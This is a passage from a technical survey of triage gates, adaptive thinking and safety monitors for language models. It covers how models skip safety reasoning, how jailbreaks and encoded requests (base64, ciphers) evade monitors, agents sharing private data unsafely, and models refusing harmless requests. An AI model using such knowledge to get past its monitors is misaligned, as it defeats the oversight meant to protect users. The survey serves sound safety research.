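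An unfamiliar attack that the fast stage doesn't flag still gets a full analysis, but so do most harmless actions. With GPT-4o-mini, the system used about 5,700 tokens per task, compared with 3,300 when the same model simply reviewed everything.

Xiang and colleagues tested the system on TrustAgent, a set of tasks in which agents can cause harm without any attacker. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it missed 21.8% of harmful cases and flagged 21.7% of harmless ones. Without the slow path, it missed 52.1% and flagged 11.3%. On a benchmark of deliberate attacks, the full system with GPT-4o-mini averaged 83.1% accuracy, compared with about 70% for the model alone. A competing defense, AGrail, was more accurate on two specialized datasets, including one about access to hospital records.

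The slow stage in ALRPHFS reviews only actions that the fast stage has not blocked, so it prevents misses but adds false alarms. Claude Code's slow stage reviews only flagged actions and can only overturn the flags, which removes false alarms but adds misses. ALRPHFS's false-positive rate of about 20% would be hard to tolerate in a coding agent that takes hundreds of actions per session.

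## Models that decide for themselves whether to think

With adaptive thinking, the model that answers a request can act as its own triage gate. It reads the request and either thinks first or answers immediately. If it answers immediately, it skips any safety reasoning it would have done in its thinking tokens.

### One model with two modes

A reasoning model often writes hundreds or thousands of thinking tokens before it answers. A hybrid reasoning model can also answer directly. Developers typically build one by fine-tuning a model on both kinds of response, with a control token or short instruction that indicates which kind to produce. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini, gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.1 as hybrid models. The user or developer can choose the mode, but in adaptive thinking the model or a router chooses it.

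Thinking improves accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with and without thinking. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model got 87.9% right with thinking and 85.1% without it, and thinking made its responses more than twice as long. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math competition, it got 53.5% right with thinking and 24.2% without.

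### Training a model to skip

AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to make a model skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate than it was originally. Each training response gets a score:

*A* = *δ* × *n* + *R* − *R*₀

Here *n* is 1 if the response skips thinking and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *R*₀ is the original model's average accuracy on the same problem. The bonus for skipping, *δ*, is 0.05 in the main experiments. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the model learns to skip thinking when its accuracy without thinking is less than five percentage points below both its accuracy with thinking and the original model's accuracy.

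If the model solves one problem 97% of the time with thinking and 94% without, the bonus for answering directly outweighs the three-point loss, and training favors the direct answer. If the figures for another problem are 90% and 60%, training favors thinking. The original model almost never skips thinking, so it would produce almost no direct answers to learn from. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore force half of the training responses to begin without thinking.

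The bonus, *δ*, works much like a gate's threshold. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters increased the share of AIME problems the model answered without thinking from 0.2% to 83.5%, and reduced its overall AIME accuracy from 34.8% to 26.7%.

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trains a model to make the choice explicitly with its first token, which is either a "short" token that begins a direct answer or a "think" token that begins a long one. The model first learns both styles by imitating a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − *γ* for a correct long answer, and −1 for any wrong answer, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1.

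If *p* is the chance that a short answer is correct and *q* the chance that a long one is, the short answer has the higher expected reward when

*p* > (1 − *γ*/2) × *q*

With *γ* at 0.1, for example, the model should answer directly whenever doing so is more than 95% as accurate as thinking.

The model's choice of whether to think depends on the first token of a response that may contain thousands, and ordinary training gave that token too little weight, especially in long responses. In one run, the model almost stopped producing long responses within 120 updates. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the first token its own constant weight in training.

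Both methods produced models that think more about harder problems. These are the shares of problems that each model answered without thinking:

| Model | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH-500 (high-school competitions) | AIME 2024 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, 1.5 billion parameters | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| AdaptThink, 7 billion parameters | 99.6% | 76.6% | 6.3% |
| Thinkless, 1.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 48.4% | 0% |

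AdaptThink shortened responses by an average of 53% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one, and both became slightly more accurate. Thinkless reduced the use of long thinking by roughly 50% to 90% on the easier benchmarks. On one set of algebra problems, it cut the average response from 3,029 tokens to 1,144, while accuracy fell from 95.8% to 94.6%.

Both teams used the same collection of about 40,000 math problems for reinforcement learning. Math is convenient because a program can check the answers. Skipping also carries over to other subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, both AdaptThink models skipped thinking on about 16% of questions and were no less accurate than the original models.

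### Why an easy request can be a harmful one

Neither reward measures harm, so these models learn to detect difficulty, and a harmful request can be easy. Suppose someone asks for a message that will frighten a former partner into keeping quiet. The message is easy to write, so a model that considers only difficulty would answer without thinking. If thinking would have led the model to recognize the threat and refuse, its decision to skip thinking is a miss.

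This argument is inferred from how the training works and may not hold in practice. A model with good safety training may refuse an obviously harmful request without thinking. It may also think about such a request because the request looks nothing like an easy math problem. Thinking doesn't always make answers safer. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that its effect depends on the model's size, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that it made three Qwen3 models more likely to give harmful answers.

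The risk could be reduced if *R* also counted harmful answers as failures. Suppose a model responded safely to a dangerous request 95% of the time with thinking and 80% without. This 15-percentage-point gap exceeds *δ*, so training with AdaptThink's rule would teach the model to think about that request. But the model could still learn to save tokens by skipping thinking when this lowered safety by up to five points, which is probably too much for requests about weapons.

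### Safety after training to think less

According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), methods for making reasoning more efficient often overlook safety. Two studies have measured safety after training models to reason more efficiently, with opposite results.

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Thinkless on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 15.3% of Thinkless's responses safe, compared with 18.3% for the model it was built from. That difference is about 12 requests and may well be due to chance. The original model was also so unsafe that its score had little room to fall.

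Even if the drop is real, skipped thinking may not be the cause. Thinkless's responses to these requests averaged 769 tokens, compared with 552 for the original model. Thinkless also involves fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which can itself weaken safety training, as *OpenThoughts* (2025) found with Qwen2.5 models. Thinkless's score fell much more, from 53.2% to 36.4%, on a test of whether models admit that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question.

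Zeng and colleagues also tested methods that shorten thinking without letting the model choose whether to think. One, L1, reduced the share of safe responses from Qwen3-8B by about 10 percentage points. But training models to prefer short, high-quality responses made two of three models safer, raising one model's share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. The effect on safety seems to depend heavily on how developers shorten the thinking.

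The other study found a clear improvement. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, train a model with its thinking mode switched off but let it reason within the visible answer when a problem requires it. The training penalizes length only once the model solves enough of the problems in a group. They call the method ASRR, and they compared it with the original models and with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of responses to two sets of safety questions that were harmless:

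| Parameters and test | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ASRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, BeaverTails | 72.1% | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| 1.5 billion, HarmfulQA | 61.1% | 61.7% | 83.4% |
| 7 billion, BeaverTails | 81.5% | 86.8% | 91.8% |
| 7 billion, HarmfulQA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 96.8% |

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues think the models became safer because they did less unnecessary reasoning about unsafe requests. The improvement is evidence against the simplest worry, that training a model on math to think less must make it less safe. But the results don't separate requests the models reasoned about from those they answered directly, so they don't show how well the models chose when to skip reasoning.

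Thinkless and the smaller ASRR model started from the same version of DeepSeek-R1, so the difference must come from the training methods, the tests or chance. Neither study shows what would happen to a large commercial model with extensive safety training.

### Models that reason with thinking switched off

Switching off a hybrid model's thinking mode doesn't necessarily stop it from reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave math and science problems to three Qwen3 models with thinking off. The thinking section was empty, but another language model classified 92% to 100% of the visible answers as containing reasoning. That figure may overstate the problem, because at least some of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a worked solution to a math problem naturally includes some.

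Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled comparison. They trained one copy of a Qwen2.5 model only on direct answers and another on a mixture of direct answers and answers with reasoning. When both were asked for direct answers to MATH-500 problems, the first model averaged 430 tokens and never used words such as "wait" and "hmm," which usually mark a change of mind. The second averaged 2,971 tokens and used such words more than 64,000 times across all its responses. It also solved 77.4% of the problems, compared with 53.1% for the first, so the extra reasoning was useful.

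They reduced this leakage by using more training data and a larger share of direct answers, taking the direct and reasoned answers from different questions, and teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. On MATH-500, their method shortened direct answers from 1,085 tokens under standard hybrid training to 585, without reducing accuracy.

A model that wrongly skips its thinking step might recover by reasoning in its visible answer. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that, before training with ASRR, a model with thinking off resumed reasoning more often on harder problems, in 42.6% of AIME responses compared with 9.4% of MATH-500 responses. They didn't examine whether dangerous requests have the same effect. Reasoning in the visible answer may also come too late for safety, because the user can already see anything harmful the model wrote before it reconsidered.

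Leakage also means that an operator who counts empty thinking sections will overestimate how often the model answers without reasoning. If developers eliminate the leakage to save tokens, they may also remove some safety reasoning that nobody knew was there.

### Deciding before any thinking has happened

A model that decides at the outset whether to think can base its decision only on the request. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, contrast this with early exit, in which a system lets the model begin thinking and repeatedly checks whether it can stop. They used six methods designed for early exit to decide whether to think at all, and also tried asking the model whether a problem needed reasoning.

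Methods that relied on prompting were often poor at deciding when a model should think. One checked separately whether the available information was enough, but it chose thinking every time and so saved nothing. Another asked the model to state its confidence. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking on 54.5% of graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%.

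Methods that used the model's internal states or output probabilities generally did better. On the same science questions, a method based on the model's uncertainty about a trial answer skipped thinking 26.8% of the time and kept accuracy at 48.0%. But no method worked best across all models and tests, and Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for the internal methods by looking at the results. An operator who had to set a threshold in advance would probably do worse.

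These experiments covered only math and science, but when a model decides whether to think also matters for safety. In the earlier example, a model might work out while thinking that mixing bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner releases chlorine, but a model that decides at the outset has to flag the request as possibly dangerous before working this out. Starting every request with a little thinking would give the model some chance to detect the danger, and would use a few extra tokens on each harmless request.

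### Training a model to think more about risk

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, take the opposite approach with a method called TARS. Their model always thinks, but they train it to vary how much. They first fine-tune it lightly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about 1,000 harmful prompts, then use reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, some harmful, some harmless, and some that look harmful but aren't.

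For a harmful prompt, the reward depends on how safe the answer is:

*r* = 1 if *h* < 0.1, and 1 − *h* otherwise

Here *h* is the highest harm score, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the answer in any category. For the other prompts, a separate model scores how helpful the answer is. A response without properly marked thinking gets no reward, whereas AdaptThink gives a bonus for skipping thinking.

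When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the model learned to refuse everything, including harmless requests, and its responses became much shorter. Adding harmless prompts kept the model reasoning, and adding ambiguous prompts reduced unnecessary refusals without making it less safe.

The trained model thinks most about unclear cases, not the most serious ones. On a set of problematic requests, it averaged 290 thinking tokens for hate speech, 306 for help with crimes and 457 for advice that calls for a qualified professional. A short refusal is often enough for hate speech, while a question about removing a car's driver-assistance system takes more thought. Some of the difference may come from planning longer replies, since the answers to the advice questions were nearly four times as long as those to the hate-speech requests.

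Models that think longer aren't always safer. As Kim and colleagues raised the share of harmful prompts in training, their models resisted more attacks but thought less and refused more harmless requests. Still, at comparable refusal rates, the 1.5-billion-parameter TARS models were safer than models trained the same way without reasoning. They also did better than several 8-billion-parameter models, including one with a specialized defense against jailbreaks.

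Inputs can make a reasoning model skip or cut short its safety reasoning. Under one automated attack, the TARS model did not properly finish the thinking stage in about 31% of its responses. It resisted 83.8% of the attacks in those cases and 92.8% when it did finish. Reinforcement learning seems to partly mitigate the problem, because a model trained only to imitate reasoning resisted 78.9% of the attacks when it did not finish thinking and 82.7% when it did.

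### A safety analysis that runs only when needed

TARS uses thinking tokens on every request. *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to add a separate safety analysis only for risky requests. The model first thinks as usual. If it detects a risk, it reviews the request and its own reasoning and writes guidance for the final answer. The model acts as its own triage gate, but it makes the decision after its usual thinking.

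The idea came from an experiment on requests that two models had already answered harmfully. Miao and colleagues showed each model the requests again with its original reasoning and asked it to check for safety problems. The models recognized the risk in 44.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests. The test included only requests that had led to harmful answers, so it doesn't show how often the same check would raise false alarms.

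They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary requests answered without the analysis and 20,000 harmful requests or jailbreaks answered with it. A further round of training ranked possible responses from best to worst: a safe answer with the analysis, a safe answer without it, an unsafe answer with it, and an unsafe answer without it. The models generated all the training responses themselves.

For Qwen3-8B, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded in one test set fell from 42.8% to 23.2%, and the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded in another fell from 13.3% to 5.7%. The model refused slightly fewer harmless requests, and its scores on three general tests barely changed. The jailbreak test came from the same collection as many of the training examples, so the gain on unfamiliar attacks could be smaller, although two other kinds of attack also succeeded less often.

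The remaining 23.2% includes attacks for which the analysis never started and attacks for which it ran but failed to produce a safe answer. The gate missed only the first kind. Since the model has already done its ordinary thinking, the gate saves only the computation needed for the extra analysis.

### Routers and adaptive thinking in products

OpenAI's GPT-5 used a router outside the model to decide whether a request needed thinking. The company later planned to add a risk-based trigger that would send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model. Someone in distress may write a short, simple message, which a router that checks only difficulty would leave with the fast model. Even with both triggers, that message would reach the reasoning model only if the distress detector flagged it.

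A separate router can also misjudge which problems are difficult for the answering model. Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with a router based on a 7-billion-parameter language model. On AIME, the router turned on thinking for only 46.7% of problems, and the system got 16.7% right. Thinkless used thinking for all of them and got 27.3% right. On the easier GSM8K problems, the router did slightly better than Thinkless while using much less thinking. Misjudging difficulty may matter less when detecting distress, since a router can check for signs of distress without predicting another model's mistakes.

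Anthropic's newer Claude models use a request's complexity to decide whether to think, so in principle they could skip thinking on a request that is easy but harmful. The experiments with small math-trained models don't show how often Claude does this. Anthropic's probe for weapons-related requests scores the exchange as Claude writes, so it should still be able to flag a dangerous answer that Claude began without thinking. When a harmful request falls outside the subjects that Anthropic's classifiers cover, Claude has to recognize the danger without their help.

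## How much safety is lost when the reasoning does not run

When a gate wrongly skips the safety reasoning, the loss of safety depends on how much the reasoning would have changed the answers. Suppose a gate sends 100 harmful requests to a model that answers without reasoning, and 30 of the answers are harmful. If reasoning would have reduced that number to 10, skipping it led to 20 extra harmful answers. If reasoning would have reduced it only to 28, skipping it led to two, and a better gate would make little difference. Reasoning can also make answers worse, in which case skipping it prevents harm.

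A model that skips its thinking still has its safety training and may refuse anyway, but a separate monitor does nothing if the gate never calls it. Most research on monitors addresses the narrower question of whether a monitor that does run should reason before it gives a verdict.

### The case for thinking

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes the best-known argument for letting a model think about safety. It argues that models fall for jailbreaks and refuse needlessly partly because they have to respond instantly, and partly because they have to infer the rules from labeled examples. OpenAI therefore taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about that text before answering.

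OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gave the model the relevant policy with each request and collected answers whose reasoning referred to the policy. It then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and answers, so that the model learned to recall the policy. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the policies.

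In one example, a user asks o1 in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, how to take payments without the police tracing him. In its thinking, o1 decodes the message, recognizes the trick, considers the policy and refuses. A check that reads only the encoded text could easily miss the request.

OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides whether they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much safety o1 would lose by answering immediately.

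A later OpenAI experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini more compute for reasoning without training them against the attacks. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased, though there were important exceptions. This is good evidence that longer reasoning can help a model resist attacks.

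Smaller models that learn safety reasoning from stronger ones seem to benefit less. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters this way. The models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, often after reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had first received a harmful answer received a safe one more than half the time.

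Pathmanathan and Huang also found that when a model gave an unsafe answer, its internal state was closer to that of the original, untrained version. Choosing whichever of eight answers was least like the original model's reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. The training had apparently added safety reasoning without fully replacing the earlier behavior. OpenAI trained its models on their own reasoning instead of a stronger model's, so o1 may not have the same weakness.

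### A decision that comes before the thinking

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether thinking changes a model's decision to refuse, using the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model received 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

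The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking and trained a probe to predict from it whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt the model refuses higher than a randomly chosen prompt it answers, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. As a yes-or-no prediction, the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally.

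The text of the first token was a much worse predictor, so the information was in the model's internal state. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, which suggests that the model leans toward refusing or complying by the time it has processed the prompt.

Thinking could still overturn this early leaning, so Ri and colleagues also cut the thinking short. They generated eight separate stretches of thinking for each prompt, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as

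*V* = 4 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of answers that refuse. *V* is 1 when half the answers refuse and 0 when they all agree. After only 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what one would see if 95% of the answers went the same way. It fell further as the thinking continued.

The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after about the first 20% of thinking. Agreement among answers at that point shows that the model has settled on a decision for the moment, but it doesn't rule out a reversal during the remaining 80%.

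Turning thinking off gives a more direct comparison. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labeled each group by whether most of its answers complied or refused. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same label either way. Thinking didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request when they thought, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. On these prompts, skipping the thinking would have made GPT-OSS-20B less safe but would have prevented some harmful answers from the other three.

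The thinking often looked more careful than it was. Three frontier models labeled each sentence in samples of the thinking as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the samples changed direction at least once, for example by raising a concern and then dismissing it. But 71% to 92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the final answer, and about three-quarters happened when at least 95% of answers would already have gone one way. When a change had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation occurs, but rarely.

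### An implicit gate inside the model

These results suggest that a model may have an implicit gate. The model forms a leaning as it reads the request, and the thinking that follows usually elaborates on it. If a disguise makes a request look harmless at first, the model may write a thousand thinking tokens and still miss the danger. Lowering an external gate's threshold would then send more requests to a thinking model without making many more answers safe. An operator who assumes that every request that received thinking also received a safety analysis would overestimate the protection.

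Prompting a model to think about safety doesn't easily solve this. One defense that Ri and colleagues tested begins the model's thinking with a five-word reminder to consider safety first. It reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7%, but increased its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. None of the nine defenses tested improved both figures for any of the four models. TARS was not among the nine. It improved safety at comparable refusal rates in its developers' tests, so better training may still make thinking more useful.

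The four models have at most 20 billion parameters, and large commercial models may deliberate more. Five other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar early separation between refusals and answers, but the researchers report no comparison with thinking turned off for those five. The study measures only refusals, not deception or mistakes over a long conversation. The harmful prompts were also deliberately difficult. Qwen3-8B complied with about 86% of one set of jailbreaks but only 12% of the requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark of direct harmful requests.

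### Thinking has different effects in different models

*SafeRBench* compared hybrid Qwen3 models of different sizes with thinking on and off, using 1,128 harmful requests balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) less safe. In mid-sized models, it led to more refusals and to answers that were less risky and harder to act on. In the largest model (235 billion parameters), it made answers riskier again.

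The benchmark paper attributes this reversal to a tendency to help whatever the request, because the largest model often treated malicious goals as legitimate. But only one model represents the large end of the range, and its training may explain the result better than its size. The result therefore doesn't show that thinking makes every very large model less safe.

The benefit for mid-sized models seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen3-8B complied more when it thought. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. Ri and colleagues mostly used jailbreaks, in which a false justification can mislead the model's reasoning, while *SafeRBench* used general collections of harmful requests. Thinking may help a model recognize an openly harmful request but also make it more likely to answer a disguised one.

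### Noticing a risk and assessing it

Agents often have to work out what an action would do, so thinking may matter more for them. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, stopped tasks that involved tools just before a potentially harmful step. They asked 20 models to write a thought and then choose the next action. Three judge models rated how far each thought went. For a request to send a customer list to an outside marketing agency, the levels would look roughly like this:

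- No recognition: the agent treats the request as routine.
- Noticing: it mentions that the list contains phone numbers but doesn't treat this as a concern.
- Assessment: it treats the personal details as a reason to stop or ask.
- Projection: it also predicts a consequence, such as a breach of privacy law.

In scenarios where no action could both fulfill the request and avoid the harm, frontier models acted unsafely 64% to 77% of the time when they showed no recognition of the risk. Noticing the risky detail without assessing the risk didn't help, as 75% to 95% of actions in those cases were unsafe. Among frontier models, the unsafe rate fell by 33 to 67 percentage points when the reasoning included an assessment of the risk, and by another 8 to 26 points when it also included a predicted consequence.

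A simple gate can probably notice phone numbers in a file, but deciding whether they are a reason to stop usually takes more analysis. An obvious danger makes a model more likely both to write a good assessment and to act safely, so the drop of 33 to 67 points doesn't measure how much that analysis adds. The ratings are also imprecise, since the judges agreed with human reviewers on only 68% of the thoughts used to check them.

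Shang and colleagues tested the effect of the written thought more directly by removing it from 150 scenarios, half of which did have a safe way to fulfill the request. These are the overall shares of unsafe actions:

| Model | With a written thought | Action only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 42.1% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 52.7% |

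The increase is about one scenario for Claude, which could easily be chance, and about 16 for Llama. These changes are much smaller than the drop between noticing and assessing, partly because many of the written thoughts contained no assessment of the risk. The test may also underestimate the value of thinking, since a model may still reason in a hidden thinking section when the written thought is removed.

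A good assessment doesn't guarantee a safe action. In the customer-list scenario, eight of nine models did not share the file when the user had asked them to check it for sensitive data. When the user instead approved the sharing in advance and said they would be unavailable, all nine shared it. Most no longer described the data as sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still raised privacy law before sharing the file.

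### Whether a separate monitor needs to reason

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning in separate monitors by training the same model with and without it. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 127,000 examples in two separate runs, once to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict and once to give only the verdict. The two versions had almost identical accuracy on standard benchmarks.

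Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the text once and outputs a verdict without writing any reasoning. Its average F1 was 82.9, compared with 82.1 and 82.5 for two larger published monitors that reason, and it used about a hundredth of the compute. Regenerating a reasoning monitor's reasoning changed its verdict on only about 5% of inputs. As with the chat models, its verdict was usually fixed before it wrote its reasons.

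Monitors that don't reason may also outperform reasoning monitors when images are involved. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that ResponseGuard, a non-reasoning monitor for text and images, detects harmful replies better than a reasoning monitor and runs about 150 times faster. Similarly, OpenAI has found that well-trained classifiers can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its reasoning model for safety classification.

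Reasoning helps more when the rules are unfamiliar. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained monitors with and without reasoning and tested them on standard benchmarks and on custom policies not seen in training. Nearly all the improvement on custom policies came from a test where the usual rules may not apply, for example in a game that permits slurs. Reasoning raised F1 on that test from 81.8 to 88.2. On the other custom test, which included bans on financial and tax advice, F1 rose only from 87.1 to 87.6.

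Reasoning can hurt when a monitor must raise very few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that it improved a monitor's overall accuracy but greatly reduced its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table compares these results, with the same base model on both sides of each row:

| Study | Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
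| Na | F1, standard benchmarks | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | F1, standard benchmarks | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | F1, custom policies | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| Chegini and colleagues | Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |

The loss of recall comes from overconfidence. In one case, a monitor initially put the chance that a harmless message was unsafe at 9%, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. When a monitor's false alarms score almost as high as its true detections, no threshold can remove the false alarms without also removing many of the true detections.

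This problem may be smaller in a cascade, because the second stage receives only the traffic that the gate escalates. It can therefore use a fairly permissive threshold, where reasoning reduces recall less or even improves it. At its default threshold, the reasoning monitor that Chegini and colleagues trained caught 76.9% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. If a gate escalates 5% of harmless traffic and such a monitor wrongly flags 15.3% of that, false alarms affect less than 0.8% of all harmless traffic. The actual rate would probably be higher, because the harmless messages that a gate escalates tend to look suspicious.

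A monitor trained to reason can keep some of the benefit when its reasoning is turned off. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one monitor to work in both modes. With reasoning off, it scored 84.7 on the standard benchmarks, compared with 83.2 for a monitor never trained to reason. Another monitor wrote one sentence of reasoning, about 15 tokens instead of 300, and did as well on those benchmarks as one that wrote full explanations. On custom policies, it scored 85.4, compared with 87.8 for full reasoning. An operator could run the brief analysis on much more traffic and keep the full one for unfamiliar rules.

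These studies show that a small trained classifier can sometimes replace a reasoning monitor. If the classifier uses little enough compute to run on everything, the operator no longer needs a gate for the category of harm it detects. But all of the studies compare one check with another, so they don't show that it is safe to skip the second stage.

### When skipping the analysis costs much

Skipping the analysis probably loses little safety when a single reading is enough to recognize the harm, as with a plainly worded request for a nerve agent. Little is also lost when thinking rarely changes the model's decision, but the model may still be unsafe. Qwen3-8B complied with most of the difficult harmful prompts with or without thinking.

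Skipping the reasoning is likely to reduce safety more when the harm becomes clear only after several steps, such as decoding a message, applying an unusual policy or tracing what a command will do to someone's files. A gate is also likely to miss these cases, because it relies on a quick reading. The average benefit of reasoning across all harmful requests may therefore understate its benefit for the ones the gate misses.

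Encoded requests are a partial exception. A model that can't decode a message without reasoning may also be unable to give a harmful answer, so skipping the reasoning might sometimes block the attack by accident. Operators shouldn't rely on this, because stronger models can do more without reasoning.

When a gate skips a separate reasoning monitor, how much safety is lost depends mainly on what else checks the traffic. A trained classifier can most easily replace the monitor when the policy is stable and there are thousands of labeled examples. Replacement is hardest when the policy is new or the harm is rare, since there may be too few examples to train either a good substitute or a good gate.

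## Designs in which a missed case gets a second look

A miss at the gate does the most damage when nothing else examines the case. To catch missed cases, operators can add more gates, check an exchange repeatedly as it develops, or review it afterwards. The model's own refusals are a further check that doesn't depend on any gate.

### Several gates, any of which can escalate

Suppose two gates read all the traffic, and a flag from either one sends a case to the second stage. A harmful case now gets through only if both gates miss it. If their recalls are *r*₁ and *r*₂ and their errors are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂), so their combined recall is

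*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)

A gate with a recall of 0.90 misses one harmful case in ten. If two such gates make independent errors, only one harmful case in a hundred gets past both, and their combined recall is 0.99. If they miss exactly the same cases, combined recall stays at 0.90.

In practice, two gates' misses are usually partly correlated. If *ρ* is that correlation, the chance that both of these gates miss a case is 0.01 + 0.09 × *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.055, so combined recall is 94.5%, which is half the improvement that independent misses would give.

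The main drawback is extra work for the second stage. If each gate flags 5% of harmless traffic, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, or 9.75% if their false alarms are independent. If the second stage catches 80% of the harmful cases it receives, raising the gates' recall from 90% to 99% raises the whole system's recall from 72% to about 79%.

OpenAI already escalates content when any one of its topic classifiers flags it. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to handle dangerous biology requests safely, and did this separately from training the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that they would be less likely to fail together. If both had learned from the same examples, an attack missing from those examples might get past both. Separate training can't guarantee different errors, though, because the people who prepare the two sets of examples may overlook the same attack. OpenAI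 doesn't report how often the model and the classifiers fail on the same request. Anthropic did measure how closely the scores of a probe and text classifiers agreed, in the comparison described earlier.

Encoded text seems to be a common weakness of monitors. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 monitors on prompts, on models' reasoning and on final answers. At all three points, encoding the request, for example in base64 or a Caesar cipher, reduced the monitors' performance more than any other attack strategy tested. Adding another gate of the same kind would probably help little against these attacks, although the benchmark doesn't show whether the monitors missed the same individual prompts.

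Another option is to train or prompt a model to predict when the gate is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on types of data that were new to them. Models that learned from examples in their prompts judged the monitor's verdicts more accurately than a baseline that always trusted the monitor. The gain was 25.8 percentage points for a weak monitor, Granite Guardian, and 13.6 points for a stronger one based on GPT-OSS. To find misses, such a model has to examine the cases that the gate passed, which are most of the traffic. An overall gain in accuracy also doesn't show how many of the corrected errors were misses rather than false alarms.

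### Jailbreaks tested against whole pipelines

Researchers often report how well a jailbreak works on a model without filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten jailbreak methods with filters in place. They collected 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with one about how bomb technology has evolved. They attacked seven models and tested six filters. All six filters checked the prompts, and five also checked the replies. An attack passed a filter only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply.

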